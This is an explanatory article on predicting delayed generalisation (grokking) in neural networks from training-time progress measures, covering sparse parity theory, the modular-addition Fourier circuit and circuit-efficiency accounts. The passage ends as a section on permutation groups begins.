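# Predicting delayed generalisation from training-time progress measures: mechanistic and information-theoretic approaches

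## Delayed generalisation and what it takes to predict it

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, occurs when a neural network fits its training examples early but begins to get unseen examples right only after a long further stretch of training. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic. Ordinary training curves do not show that it is coming. As Xu (2026) notes in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise, or may never do so. Progress measures are quantities that researchers compute during training to try to tell these cases apart before test accuracy changes.

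### Addition modulo a prime

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) on 30 per cent of these pairs, about 3,830, and held out the remaining 8,940 or so for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to mark 6 as the successor of 5, so it has to learn any structure from the training pairs.

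A neural network is a list of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. For each pair, the recipe produces intermediate values, called activations, and then a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. The loss measures how far those probabilities are from the truth. Here it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over pairs. It is zero when the right answer always has probability 1, and about 4.7 when all 113 answers are equally probable. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of pairs for which the right answer has the highest probability. At each training step, an optimiser computes the loss on training pairs and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

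In these runs, training accuracy quickly reaches 100 per cent. Test accuracy stays low for thousands of steps, then climbs to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, call the three phases memorisation, plateau and generalisation. The memorisation time is the first step at which training accuracy passes a set threshold, and the grokking time is the first step at which test accuracy does. Power and colleagues used 99 per cent for both.

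Plateaus can be far longer than this. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, training accuracy was near perfect before step 1,000, but test accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. The delay grows when there is less training data. On a table of permutations, with 25 to 30 per cent of it in the training set, each cut of 1 per cent in the data raised the median grokking time by 40 to 50 per cent, so five such cuts would multiply it by between five and eight. Memorisation time did not grow in this way. Networks learning x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 had not generalised when the training budget ran out, even with 95 per cent of the table for training.

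Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, by 0.1 per cent under the usual settings of both groups. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures their overall size (two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5). How far grokking depends on weight decay is not fully settled. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on their addition task without some form of regularisation, the family of restraints that includes weight decay, whereas Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for the million-step division run.

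The seed of a run is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights. Runs that differ only in their seed can still generalise at different steps. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Nanda and colleagues worked out the circuit that a trained network uses for modular addition, which turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

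### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

Some sudden jumps in performance come from how researchers score it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, about language models that seem to gain abilities abruptly as they get larger. If a task needs five correct symbols in a row and the model gets each one right with probability p, the share of fully correct answers is roughly p⁵. As p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that share rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, and the curve bends more sharply for longer answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities.

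Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, made a similar case about training time rather than model size, using a model simple enough to solve analytically. A linear "student" learns to copy a linear "teacher", and an answer counts as correct when its squared error is below a fixed threshold. When there are more training examples than input dimensions, both losses fall towards zero, but late in training the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of about 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. At λ = 0.9 the factor is about 380. The training loss therefore falls below the threshold much earlier than the test loss, and the accuracy curves show the delay typical of grokking, although nothing special happens in the model when either loss crosses the threshold.

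That settles the question for linear students, but not for modular arithmetic. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the test loss rises from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it falls, so a continuous metric was getting worse for most of the plateau. In work on language models, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from different random seeds still fell into separate clusters under a continuous error score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the tipping point also remained under continuous metrics. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, which seems right.

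Every comparison should therefore include test loss. If a progress measure changes before test accuracy but no earlier than test loss, its lead only reflects that accuracy is a coarse score.

### What counts as a progress measure

The term "progress measure" comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), who studied networks learning the parity of a few relevant bits among many irrelevant ones in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They used it for a single number that is computed from the state of training, in practice the weights, and is "predictive of the time to successful convergence". Nanda and colleagues asked for metrics that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and that vary more smoothly than the transition does.

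*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a less demanding formal definition, which requires only some rule for turning the quantity into a yes-or-no signal of whether the phenomenon is occurring. Test accuracy itself would meet this definition. So when two papers both report a successful progress measure, they may have shown quite different things.

In practice, a measure can also meet some of the three conditions without meeting the others. A counter of training steps increases smoothly and starts long before grokking, but it doesn't explain why one run generalises and another does not. Fitting the training set is a more serious example. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, found that memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, so anything that changes while a network memorises will also change before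 grokking. A cause can be early without being smooth. Barak and colleagues found that the time to success depends heavily on the initial weights, which the seed fixes before training starts and which therefore can't track progress during training. The strength of the circuit that produces the answers could also grow in step with test accuracy, in which case it would be causal and possibly smooth but would give no advance warning.

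The causal condition is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires intervening in training runs, not just observing them. An experimenter has to change the quantity during training, keep everything else as constant as possible, and check whether the grokking time changes.

### Four tasks

People put progress measures to four different uses, and success at one does not carry over to the next.

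A study that explains a finished run is the easiest kind to set up, because the researcher can use the whole record, including the final network, to work out what happened during the plateau. Most existing evidence comes from such studies. In the usual procedure, as Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to saved copies of the weights from earlier in training.

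Predicting *whether* a run will generalise means giving an answer during the plateau. Such predictions can only be tested on a set of runs that includes failures, because if every run groks, always predicting grokking is never wrong. Predicting *when* a run will generalise is a separate problem, and testing it requires runs with different grokking times. Preferably, these runs have identical settings and differ only in their seeds, since otherwise a forecaster could do well just by knowing that less data means a longer wait.

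Detecting the change as it happens is useful, for instance for deciding when to save a copy of the network, but it does not require predicting the change. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, calls the result a nowcast.

### Scoring a measure on five runs

Scoring a measure as a forecast requires first turning it into an alarm, usually by fixing a threshold in advance and recording the step at which the measure crosses it. The lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that never generalise on which the alarm goes off. Here are five invented runs with two invented measures, A and B.

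| Run | Grokking time | Alarm from A | Lead of A | Alarm from B | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 5,950 | 50 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 7,960 | 40 | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 10,940 | 60 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 14,950 | 50 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | never (stopped at 40,000) | none | – | 9,000 | false alarm |

Rank correlation measures how consistently runs with earlier alarms also generalise earlier. Spearman's version, for n runs without ties, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a run's rank by alarm time and its rank by grokking time. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Only runs 1 to 4 have a grokking time, so n = 4. Measure A puts them in the right order, so every d is zero and ρ = 1. Measure B swaps runs 1 and 2, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

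Rule A has the higher rank correlation, but its median lead is only 50 steps in runs that last thousands, so the plateau is over by the time it raises the alarm. Rule B has a median lead of 5,750 steps, but it raises a false alarm on run 5, which gives it a false-alarm rate of one out of one, against zero out of one for A. A third rule that raised the alarm at step 1,000 in every run would have longer leads than either but provide no information. This is why Howe insists on reporting ranking skill and lead together, after two real alarm rules tied at a rank correlation of 0.977 but had median leads of 975 and 50 steps.

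Run 5 also calls for some caution. With only one negative run, the false-alarm rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent, and Howe requires at least five negatives in each part of the data. "Never" here also means only "not by step 40,000". Power and colleagues usually trained for 100,000 steps, and their division run would have counted as a failure under that budget. An alarm on such a run might be false, or it might be correct but early.

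### Two ways of sorting the measures

Mechanistic and information-theoretic progress measures are answers to separate questions, though discussions often treat them as opposite ends of one scale.

Progress measures differ in whether defining them requires knowledge of the solution. A mechanistic measure requires it, unlike a task-independent one. For example, the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues is the loss after deleting every frequency that the finished addition circuit does not use, so computing it requires knowing which frequencies those are. Measures also differ in whether they are calculated from weights, activations or outputs, and in whether their formulas use information-theoretic quantities, namely entropy (how uncertain a variable is) or mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another). Both mechanistic and task-independent measures include some that use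 these quantities and some that do not.

| | Uses entropy or mutual information | Uses neither |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the solution | Mutual information between a neuron's activation and a known feature of the solution | Restricted loss |
| Does not need it | Synergy: information that several neurons carry only jointly | Weight norm |

The weight norm is the clearest exception to the supposed scale. It is task-independent, because anyone can compute it from a network's weights without knowing what the network is for, but it is not information-theoretic, because an entropy needs a probability distribution and the norm is computed from one fixed list of numbers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, studied losses as a function of the norm and induced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules. To see how the norm differs from an entropy, suppose a network has two weights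 of 1 in successive layers, and its units pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves every output the same, and so any entropy of the outputs, but raises the norm of the pair from 1.41 to 2.06.

Confusing the two questions leads to odd groupings. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) groups the weight norm with the Fourier gap, a measure from parity learning, as mostly heuristics. The only thing they share is that neither involves an entropy. Computing the Fourier gap requires knowing which input bits matter, whereas the weight norm can be computed without any knowledge of the task.

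Of the two, the need for the solution matters more for forecasting. A measure derived from a finished circuit can be used on a new run only if that run will form the same kind of circuit, or if theory supplies the solution beforehand. The weight norm can be computed from the first step of any run, but it measures only the size of the weights and doesn't show what they compute.

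## Evidence from theory: the Fourier gap in parity learning

Barak and colleagues studied sparse parity, a task simple enough to allow proofs about how training finds the solution. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k particular bits, which the learner must identify. For example, if n = 40 and the relevant bits are numbers 4, 17 and 30, the label is x₄x₁₇x₃₀. It is +1 when an even number of those three bits are −1, and the other 37 bits don't affect it.

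There are 9,880 ways to choose three bits out of 40, and a choice with two correct bits predicts the label no better than a choice with none. If the label is the parity of bits 4, 17 and 30, the parity of bits 4, 17 and 31 matches it only when x₃₀ equals x₃₁, which happens half the time for random inputs. Accuracy therefore stays at 50 per cent, and the loss stays flat, until the search is nearly over.

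The difficulty is computational rather than a shortage of data. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so after 20 examples the expected number that still fit is about 0.01. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports, in a review of the theory, that a learner that works only from noisy averages over the data needs on the order of nᵏ queries, which here means 64,000 up to a constant factor.

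In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues drew new random examples at every step. The model had no fixed training set to memorise, so training and test accuracy both stayed at 50 per cent and then rose together. This long plateau followed by a jump is not grokking in the strict sense. Grokking on parity needs a fixed training set, which they used only in some additional runs.

### Fourier coefficients and the gap

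Any function f of n such bits is a weighted sum of parities. The parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x at the positions in the set S. Its weight is the Fourier coefficient f̂(S), the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs, which measures how well f correlates with χ_S.

The majority of three bits is a convenient example. It agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so its coefficient on {1} is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. Working out the rest in the same way gives

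Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The Fourier gap compares coefficients just below and just above the size of the hidden set. Let S have k elements. A function f has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every subset S⁻ of S with k − 1 elements and every set S⁺ with k + 1 elements that contains S. For the majority of three bits and S = {1, 2}, both sides have size 1/2 and the gap is zero. With five bits, the coefficients on single bits are 3/8 and those on triples are 1/8 in size, so the gap at any pair is 1/4.

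### How the gap moves the weights

These coefficients matter because they appear in the gradient. Suppose a single neuron outputs w·x when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If its weights all start at 1 and n is odd, the neuron is active exactly when most bits are +1. The loss is −y times the output, so it decreases as the output correlates more strongly with the label y. Averaged over all inputs, gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ over the inputs on which the neuron is active.

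Because y = χ_S(x) and xᵢ² = 1, multiplying y by xᵢ removes bit i from the product if the bit is relevant, leaving a parity of k − 1 bits. If the bit is irrelevant, the multiplication adds it, giving a parity of k + 1 bits. The push on weight i is therefore a Fourier coefficient of the neuron's on/off function, at a set of size k − 1 for a relevant weight and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. A Fourier gap means that every relevant weight gets a larger push than every irrelevant one.

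In the five-bit case with k = 2, the on/off function's coefficients are half as large as the majority's. One step with learning rate 1 raises the two relevant weights from 1 to 1.1875 and lowers the three irrelevant ones to 0.9375. The loss has hardly begun to fall, and a single neuron of this kind could not represent the parity, but the relevant bits can already be identified from the weights.

The ratio between the two pushes, (n − k)/(k − 1), improves for larger problems, but both pushes become tiny. With n = 41 and k = 4, the push on a relevant weight is about 0.0016. A gradient estimated from 32 random examples has noise of about 0.125 on each weight, nearly 80 times as large. But the push accumulates faster than the noise because it always has the same direction, while the noise partly cancels. If the push kept its initial size, its total would equal the accumulated noise after about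 6,000 steps.

### What the theorems assume and prove

The main theorem of Barak and colleagues applies to a network with one hidden layer of such neurons, uniformly random inputs, an even k, and an odd n that is large compared with k. It assumes that the hidden layer's width is at least of order 2ᵏ and that each batch has on the order of nᵏ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a suitable random initialisation and schedules for the learning rate and weight decay, stochastic gradient descent then learns the parity to any chosen accuracy, whichever k bits are relevant.

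The most important assumption is the large batch size, which brings the gradient noise below the gap, so the relevant bits stand out after a single step. The theorem shows that the gradient contains enough information to identify these bits from the start, but it does not describe a network that takes thousands of small, noisy steps. It assumes an even k because the majority function's Fourier coefficients vanish on sets of even size, so an odd k would leave no gap, though in practice networks learn odd parities too.

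Another result does describe a plateau, in an idealised network. The network splits the input into k equal blocks with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of every block, and multiplies the sums. With the same loss and exact gradients, the irrelevant weights do not change. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so growth in one speeds up the rest. Barak and colleagues proved that, when k is at least 3, almost all of the training time passes before the error drops below 49 per cent, and that the share of training time left after that point shrinks as the blocks get larger.

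For example, suppose k = 4, each block has 25 bits, and every weight starts at 1. A relevant weight u then follows du/dt = u³, so u = 1/√(1 − s), where s is the elapsed time as a fraction of the time the weights take to diverge.

| Share of time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 75% | 2 | 50.5% |
| 96% | 5 | 62% |
| 99% | 10 | 92% |

For three quarters of the run, accuracy is almost useless for predicting when training will finish, but the weight can be used throughout. The quantity 1/u² falls linearly to zero, so anyone who knew which weight to track could extrapolate to the finishing time. This is about as good as a progress measure could be, though it depends on exact gradients and a network designed around the known solution.

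### The quantity in the plots

The experiments covered much more ordinary training. Barak and colleagues tried 15 configurations, including networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with oscillating activation functions, and transformers. They used n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 random trials reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one of the learning rates they tried.

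To show hidden progress in such runs, they plotted the largest distance any weight had moved from its initial value. This distance rose gradually while loss and accuracy were still flat. Unlike the Fourier gap, it is task-independent, since computing it requires only the initial and current weights. They also tracked a relaxed version of the gap during training, but the theory does not cover its growth.

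The proof gives a reason to expect the plotted quantity to measure progress, since relevant weights receive larger gradients and should eventually move furthest, but it does not guarantee this at every stage. Early in a small-batch run, the weight that has moved most may be the one with the noisiest gradients, and the measure would rise even with random labels. The problem is worse on a fixed training set, because memorising the examples also moves weights. A run that memorises but never generalises would therefore test whether the measure wrongly predicts generalisation, but the fresh-data experiments could not include such a run.

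The plots are evidence against the explanation that the network searches at random until it finds the right bits. In that case, nothing would build up during the plateau and no measure could track it. The average training time cannot rule this out, because a random search would also take roughly nᵏ tries. But the time to success in these networks depends heavily on the initial weights, and in a memoryless search the starting point should soon stop mattering. Together with the analysis of the gradient, this makes gradual amplification the more convincing explanation.

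### An order of magnitude, not a date

In the experiments, training time grew roughly as a constant times n raised to a multiple of k. At n = 30, training for nᵏ steps would mean 900 steps for k = 2, 27,000 for k = 3 and 810,000 for k = 4. The last figure is more than the step limit within which the networks succeeded, so the true exponent must be smaller or the constant must be well below 1. The form n^O(k) specifies neither the exponent nor the constant, and the exponent has a large effect, since doubling it for k = 3 turns 27,000 steps into 729 million.

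The number of steps also depends on the batch size. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a later result on a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient component. This variant learns a parity in a number of steps proportional to log n if each batch has about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. For 40 bits and k = 3, that means batches of about 1,600 examples. The total computation remains large, but the plateau measured in steps almost disappears.

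None of this predicts when an individual run will generalise. In the idealised network with k = 4, starting the four relevant weights at 0.8 instead of 1 makes training take 56 per cent longer. Two seeds can easily differ by that much, but the scaling law is the same for both. Forecasting one run requires a measure computed during that run, and Barak and colleagues did not develop their measure into an alarm with a threshold, a lead time and a false-alarm rate.

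### How much of this is heuristic

The Fourier gap has an exact definition, a formula gives its size for the majority function, and a theorem connects it to successful learning. Few other progress measures have similar theoretical support. The criticism in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* that such measures are mostly heuristics therefore does not apply to the Fourier gap. Gu and colleagues also object that existing work does not adequately explain why a good progress measure tracks grokking, but for parity at least part of the explanation exists.

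The charge is fairer when made against the curve in the plots. Nanda and colleagues were right to credit Barak and colleagues with proving the amplification but to describe their progress measure as heuristic. No theorem establishes how far the largest weight must move before accuracy rises, or that it moves smoothly in a standard network trained with small batches.

Another advantage of parity is that the experimenter knows the relevant bits before training begins, and so can compute the Fourier gap from the first step. The usual procedure, described by Barez and colleagues, requires a fully trained network.

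### A sparse subnetwork

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied the same task as a competition between groups of neurons. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, which produces true grokking. They used n = 40 and k = 3 and repeated the training with five seeds.

The paper's first measure counts the neurons the network uses. Neurons are removed in order of their incoming weights, smallest first, to find the smallest network that still gives the same prediction as the full one on every input. After grokking, six neurons were enough in three of the runs and eight in the other two. Eight is the number needed to give each of the 2³ patterns of three bits its own neuron, and the paper also constructs a six-neuron solution. The trained networks may use one of these designs, but this is a guess from the counts. A four-neuron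 solution also exists, but none of the runs found it.

The number of active neurons fell at the same time as the test loss, so it detects the transition but gives no advance warning of it. It would otherwise be attractive for monitoring, because computing it requires neither test labels nor knowing which bits are relevant.

The other measure was the average norm of the neurons that end up in the sparse group. Until slightly before grokking, it was about the same as for the remaining neurons and for a random group of equal size. Then it grew rapidly, while the norms of most other neurons shrank. This growth can't serve as a warning during training, because identifying the six or eight neurons requires the finished network. Merrill and colleagues believe that the norm growth causes the sparse group to take over. They did not test this by intervening on the norms, but the pattern also appeared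 with a tenth of the weight decay and with k = 4.

This later, faster growth need not conflict with the slow progress that Barak and colleagues plotted, because the training data and the quantities measured both differ. A neuron's norm combines all 40 of its incoming weights, so it responds weakly to changes in three of them. If 40 weights start at 1 and the three relevant ones grow by half, the largest weight movement goes from 0 to 0.5, but the norm rises by less than 5 per cent. The weights on the relevant bits could therefore grow for a long time before the norm curve separates from the others.

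More recent evidence also suggests that the network's representation changes before test accuracy rises. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) applied task-independent measures to several tasks, including the 40-bit, three-bit parity task. One measure is the critical dimension, the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the network's last hidden layer has at least an even chance of keeping the classes separable by flat boundaries. A lower value means a better-organised representation. Averaged over three seeds, 5 to 50 per cent of the total fall in critical dimension on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and architecture. These figures include the steps in which the network was still fitting its training set, so not all of the early fall happened during the plateau.

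## Evidence from reverse engineering: measures built on the learned circuit

Unlike in parity learning, nobody knew in advance what solution a transformer would learn for addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues therefore reverse-engineered a trained network first, then built progress measures from the circuit they found.

### Addition by rotation

The circuit places each number at an angle on a circle. With modulus 7, one step is a seventh of a full turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. This is correct because 3 + 6 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

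The circuit then scores every possible answer. For inputs a and b, the answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/7. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers 0 to 6 wind around the circle. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the top score at every frequency. These are the scores for 3 + 6:

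| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. With both frequencies, the scores are 2 and 0.40, so the margin grows from 0.38 to 1.60.

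A single frequency is much less reliable with modulus 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

The network does this in three stages. Its embedding, a table that turns each input number into a list of 128 values, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The middle of the network multiplies them, following the school identities

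cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The last stage combines cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with fixed values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) to get cos(w(a + b − c)), then sums the results over several frequencies w. These sums are the network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities.

### Testing the account by deletion

The main network had one transformer layer, with an attention stage that mixes information from the two inputs, followed by 512 hidden neurons. It trained for 40,000 steps with a weight decay of 1, using the whole training set at every step.

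A Fourier transform rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves. Modulus 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies, and the trained network used five, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

A good fit could still be a coincidence, so they also changed the network and measured the effect.

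| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete everything from the logits except the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete the hidden layer's ten directions for the key frequencies | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, so the last change makes the network worse than guessing. The two before it improve the network, which suggests that everything outside the key frequencies is leftover noise. The same pattern appeared in four more seeds, where deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Replacing 433 neurons in the hidden layer with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency, raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

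### Three measures

Restricted loss applies the deletion test to a network that is still training. To compute it, researchers run a saved copy of the weights on all 12,769 pairs and apply a Fourier transform to the logits. They set every wave to zero except the constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, then transform back and compute the loss. A low value means that the circuit could already solve the task if nothing else interfered with it.

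Excluded loss uses the opposite deletion, removing the key frequencies and keeping the rest, and is measured only on training pairs. Memorised answers should survive this because memorisation is spread over all frequencies. If the network gets its training answers from the circuit, the deletion destroys them. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network switches from memorisation to the circuit, even while ordinary training loss stays close to zero.

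The third measure, Fourier sparsity, is the Gini coefficient of the sizes of the Fourier components in either the embedding or the map from hidden neurons to logits. The coefficient measures how unequal the sizes are. For four components, it is 0 if all are the same size and 0.75 if only one is above zero. Fourier sparsity depends on the choice of sines and cosines, but it does not require the list of key frequencies.

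### The three phases

Plotted over the main run, the measures divide training into three phases.

| | Memorisation (to step 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Fourier sparsity | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

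The sum of squared weights also fell during circuit formation, and fell faster during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues interpret this to mean that weight decay drives both phases. In their account, it first favours the circuit, which needs smaller weights, and then removes the memorised solution, whose wrong answers on unseen pairs had been outweighing the circuit's output.

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 steps before the test loss fell. The test loss was flat during those steps, so the early change is not just a side effect of measuring generalisation by accuracy. Sparsity is less useful as an early warning because most of its increase came during cleanup.

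All five seeds finished memorising at around step 1,400, but their later phases came at different times, so memorisation time does not help predict when each of these runs will grok. Nanda and colleagues also plotted a run without weight decay, which never generalised, and its excluded loss did not rise. But this is only one failed run, and anyone who knew that weight decay was off could have predicted the failure without the measure.

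### Frequencies read from the finished network

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the weights at the end of training, and these frequencies differ between runs. With one of the other seeds, the network used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and with another it used 40, 44 and 53. Neither network shares a key frequency with the main run, so calculating restricted loss with the main run's frequencies would remove all the key frequencies these two networks use.

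Choosing the frequencies afterwards also makes progress look steadier than it may have been. If the strengths of 56 frequencies started at zero and drifted at random, and an analyst picked the five that ended highest, those five would on average have reached half their final strength halfway through the run. Their curves would show smooth growth even though nothing was driving it.

The excluded-loss curve is stronger evidence than this, because it measures an effect on the network's answers. If deleting the key frequencies at step 5,000 raises the training loss, the network is using them at that step. The curves therefore accurately describe what happened during the plateau, but they fail as a forecast because nobody could have drawn them at the time. Nanda and colleagues state that they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the timing.

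### Versions that need no finished network

A footnote in the same paper describes a way around the problem, which is to delete each of the 56 frequencies on its own, compute the training loss each time, and keep the largest value. This works on any saved copy of the network, and Nanda and colleagues found its curves broadly similar to those of the original measure. They did not turn it into an alarm, which would require a baseline from networks that only memorise, because some frequency will always matter most, even in a network with no circuit.

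Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use a related method. They project the logits onto the cosine patterns of all 56 frequencies, then count that part as the output of the generalising circuit and the rest as memorisation. In one run picked at random, the circuit's share of the correct logit had overtaken the memorised share by step 1,500. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

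Varma and colleagues point out that the split is biased because both methods give high scores to the right answers on training pairs. For example, a pure lookup table could give a score of 1 to the right answer for each training pair and 0 to everything else. If the training set contains 30 per cent of the pairs, about 30 per cent of the variance in the table's scores lies along the cosine patterns. The measure would therefore show a partly built circuit in a network that has none, so the crossing at step 1,500 probably comes too early.

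Neither variant requires the finished network, but both require knowing in advance that the solution consists of cosines in a + b − c. Because that knowledge came from earlier networks trained on the same task, the variants can give a real forecast only for new runs of modular addition.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues mainly examine why the network abandons a memorised solution that already fits the training set. Their answer depends on efficiency, the size of the logits that a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Suppose two circuits both give the right answer a logit of 10, one with a norm of 30 and the other with a norm of 20. Weight decay penalises the squared norm, which is 900 for the first circuit and 400 for the second. Training can lower the penalty and keep the same answers by moving weight from the first circuit to the second.

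Grokking then needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. This was tested in a small simulation in which gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and one correct only on the training set. When both conditions held, the test loss fell late. When the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned equally fast, there was no delay.

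Dataset size matters because a memorising network must store each extra example, whereas a circuit that adds correctly already handles it. A test of this compared networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that get more than 95 per cent of their logits from the cosine patterns. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, but the generalising ones did not, although results varied a good deal between seeds.

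The two solutions should then be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported.

The first is ungrokking. A network that has already generalised should lose the ability if training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size, even though it sees no new examples. In the experiments, test accuracy fell sharply from near-perfect to near-zero as the subset shrank. The drop came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tested. The theory predicts this too, because decay favours efficiency whatever its strength. Most of the nine further tasks gave the same result.

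The second is semi-grokking, in which a network trained on a dataset near the critical size settles on a mixture of memorising and generalising circuits, and generalises late but only partly. The theory allows this but does not strictly require it. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six showed it clearly, and one of these ended with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Other runs levelled off only temporarily, including one that stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million steps and then rose to 100 per cent.

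These predictions were made in advance, which few explanations of grokking can claim. But they concern whether a network with a given amount of data will eventually generalise, not when. Varma and colleagues leave open why grokking time grows so steeply on small datasets, and they measured efficiency in separately trained networks instead of following it through a single run. They also call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept". Reaching about 70 per cent test accuracy took roughly 2,000 examples when training started from random weights, but only 800 to 1,000 when it started from a network that had already generalised. Their theory also leaves grokking without weight decay unexplained, though they suspect other pressures towards small weights could account for it.

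### Permutations, and two accounts of one network

Modular addition might be an unusually convenient case. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) therefore studies groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Its main example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network sees two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

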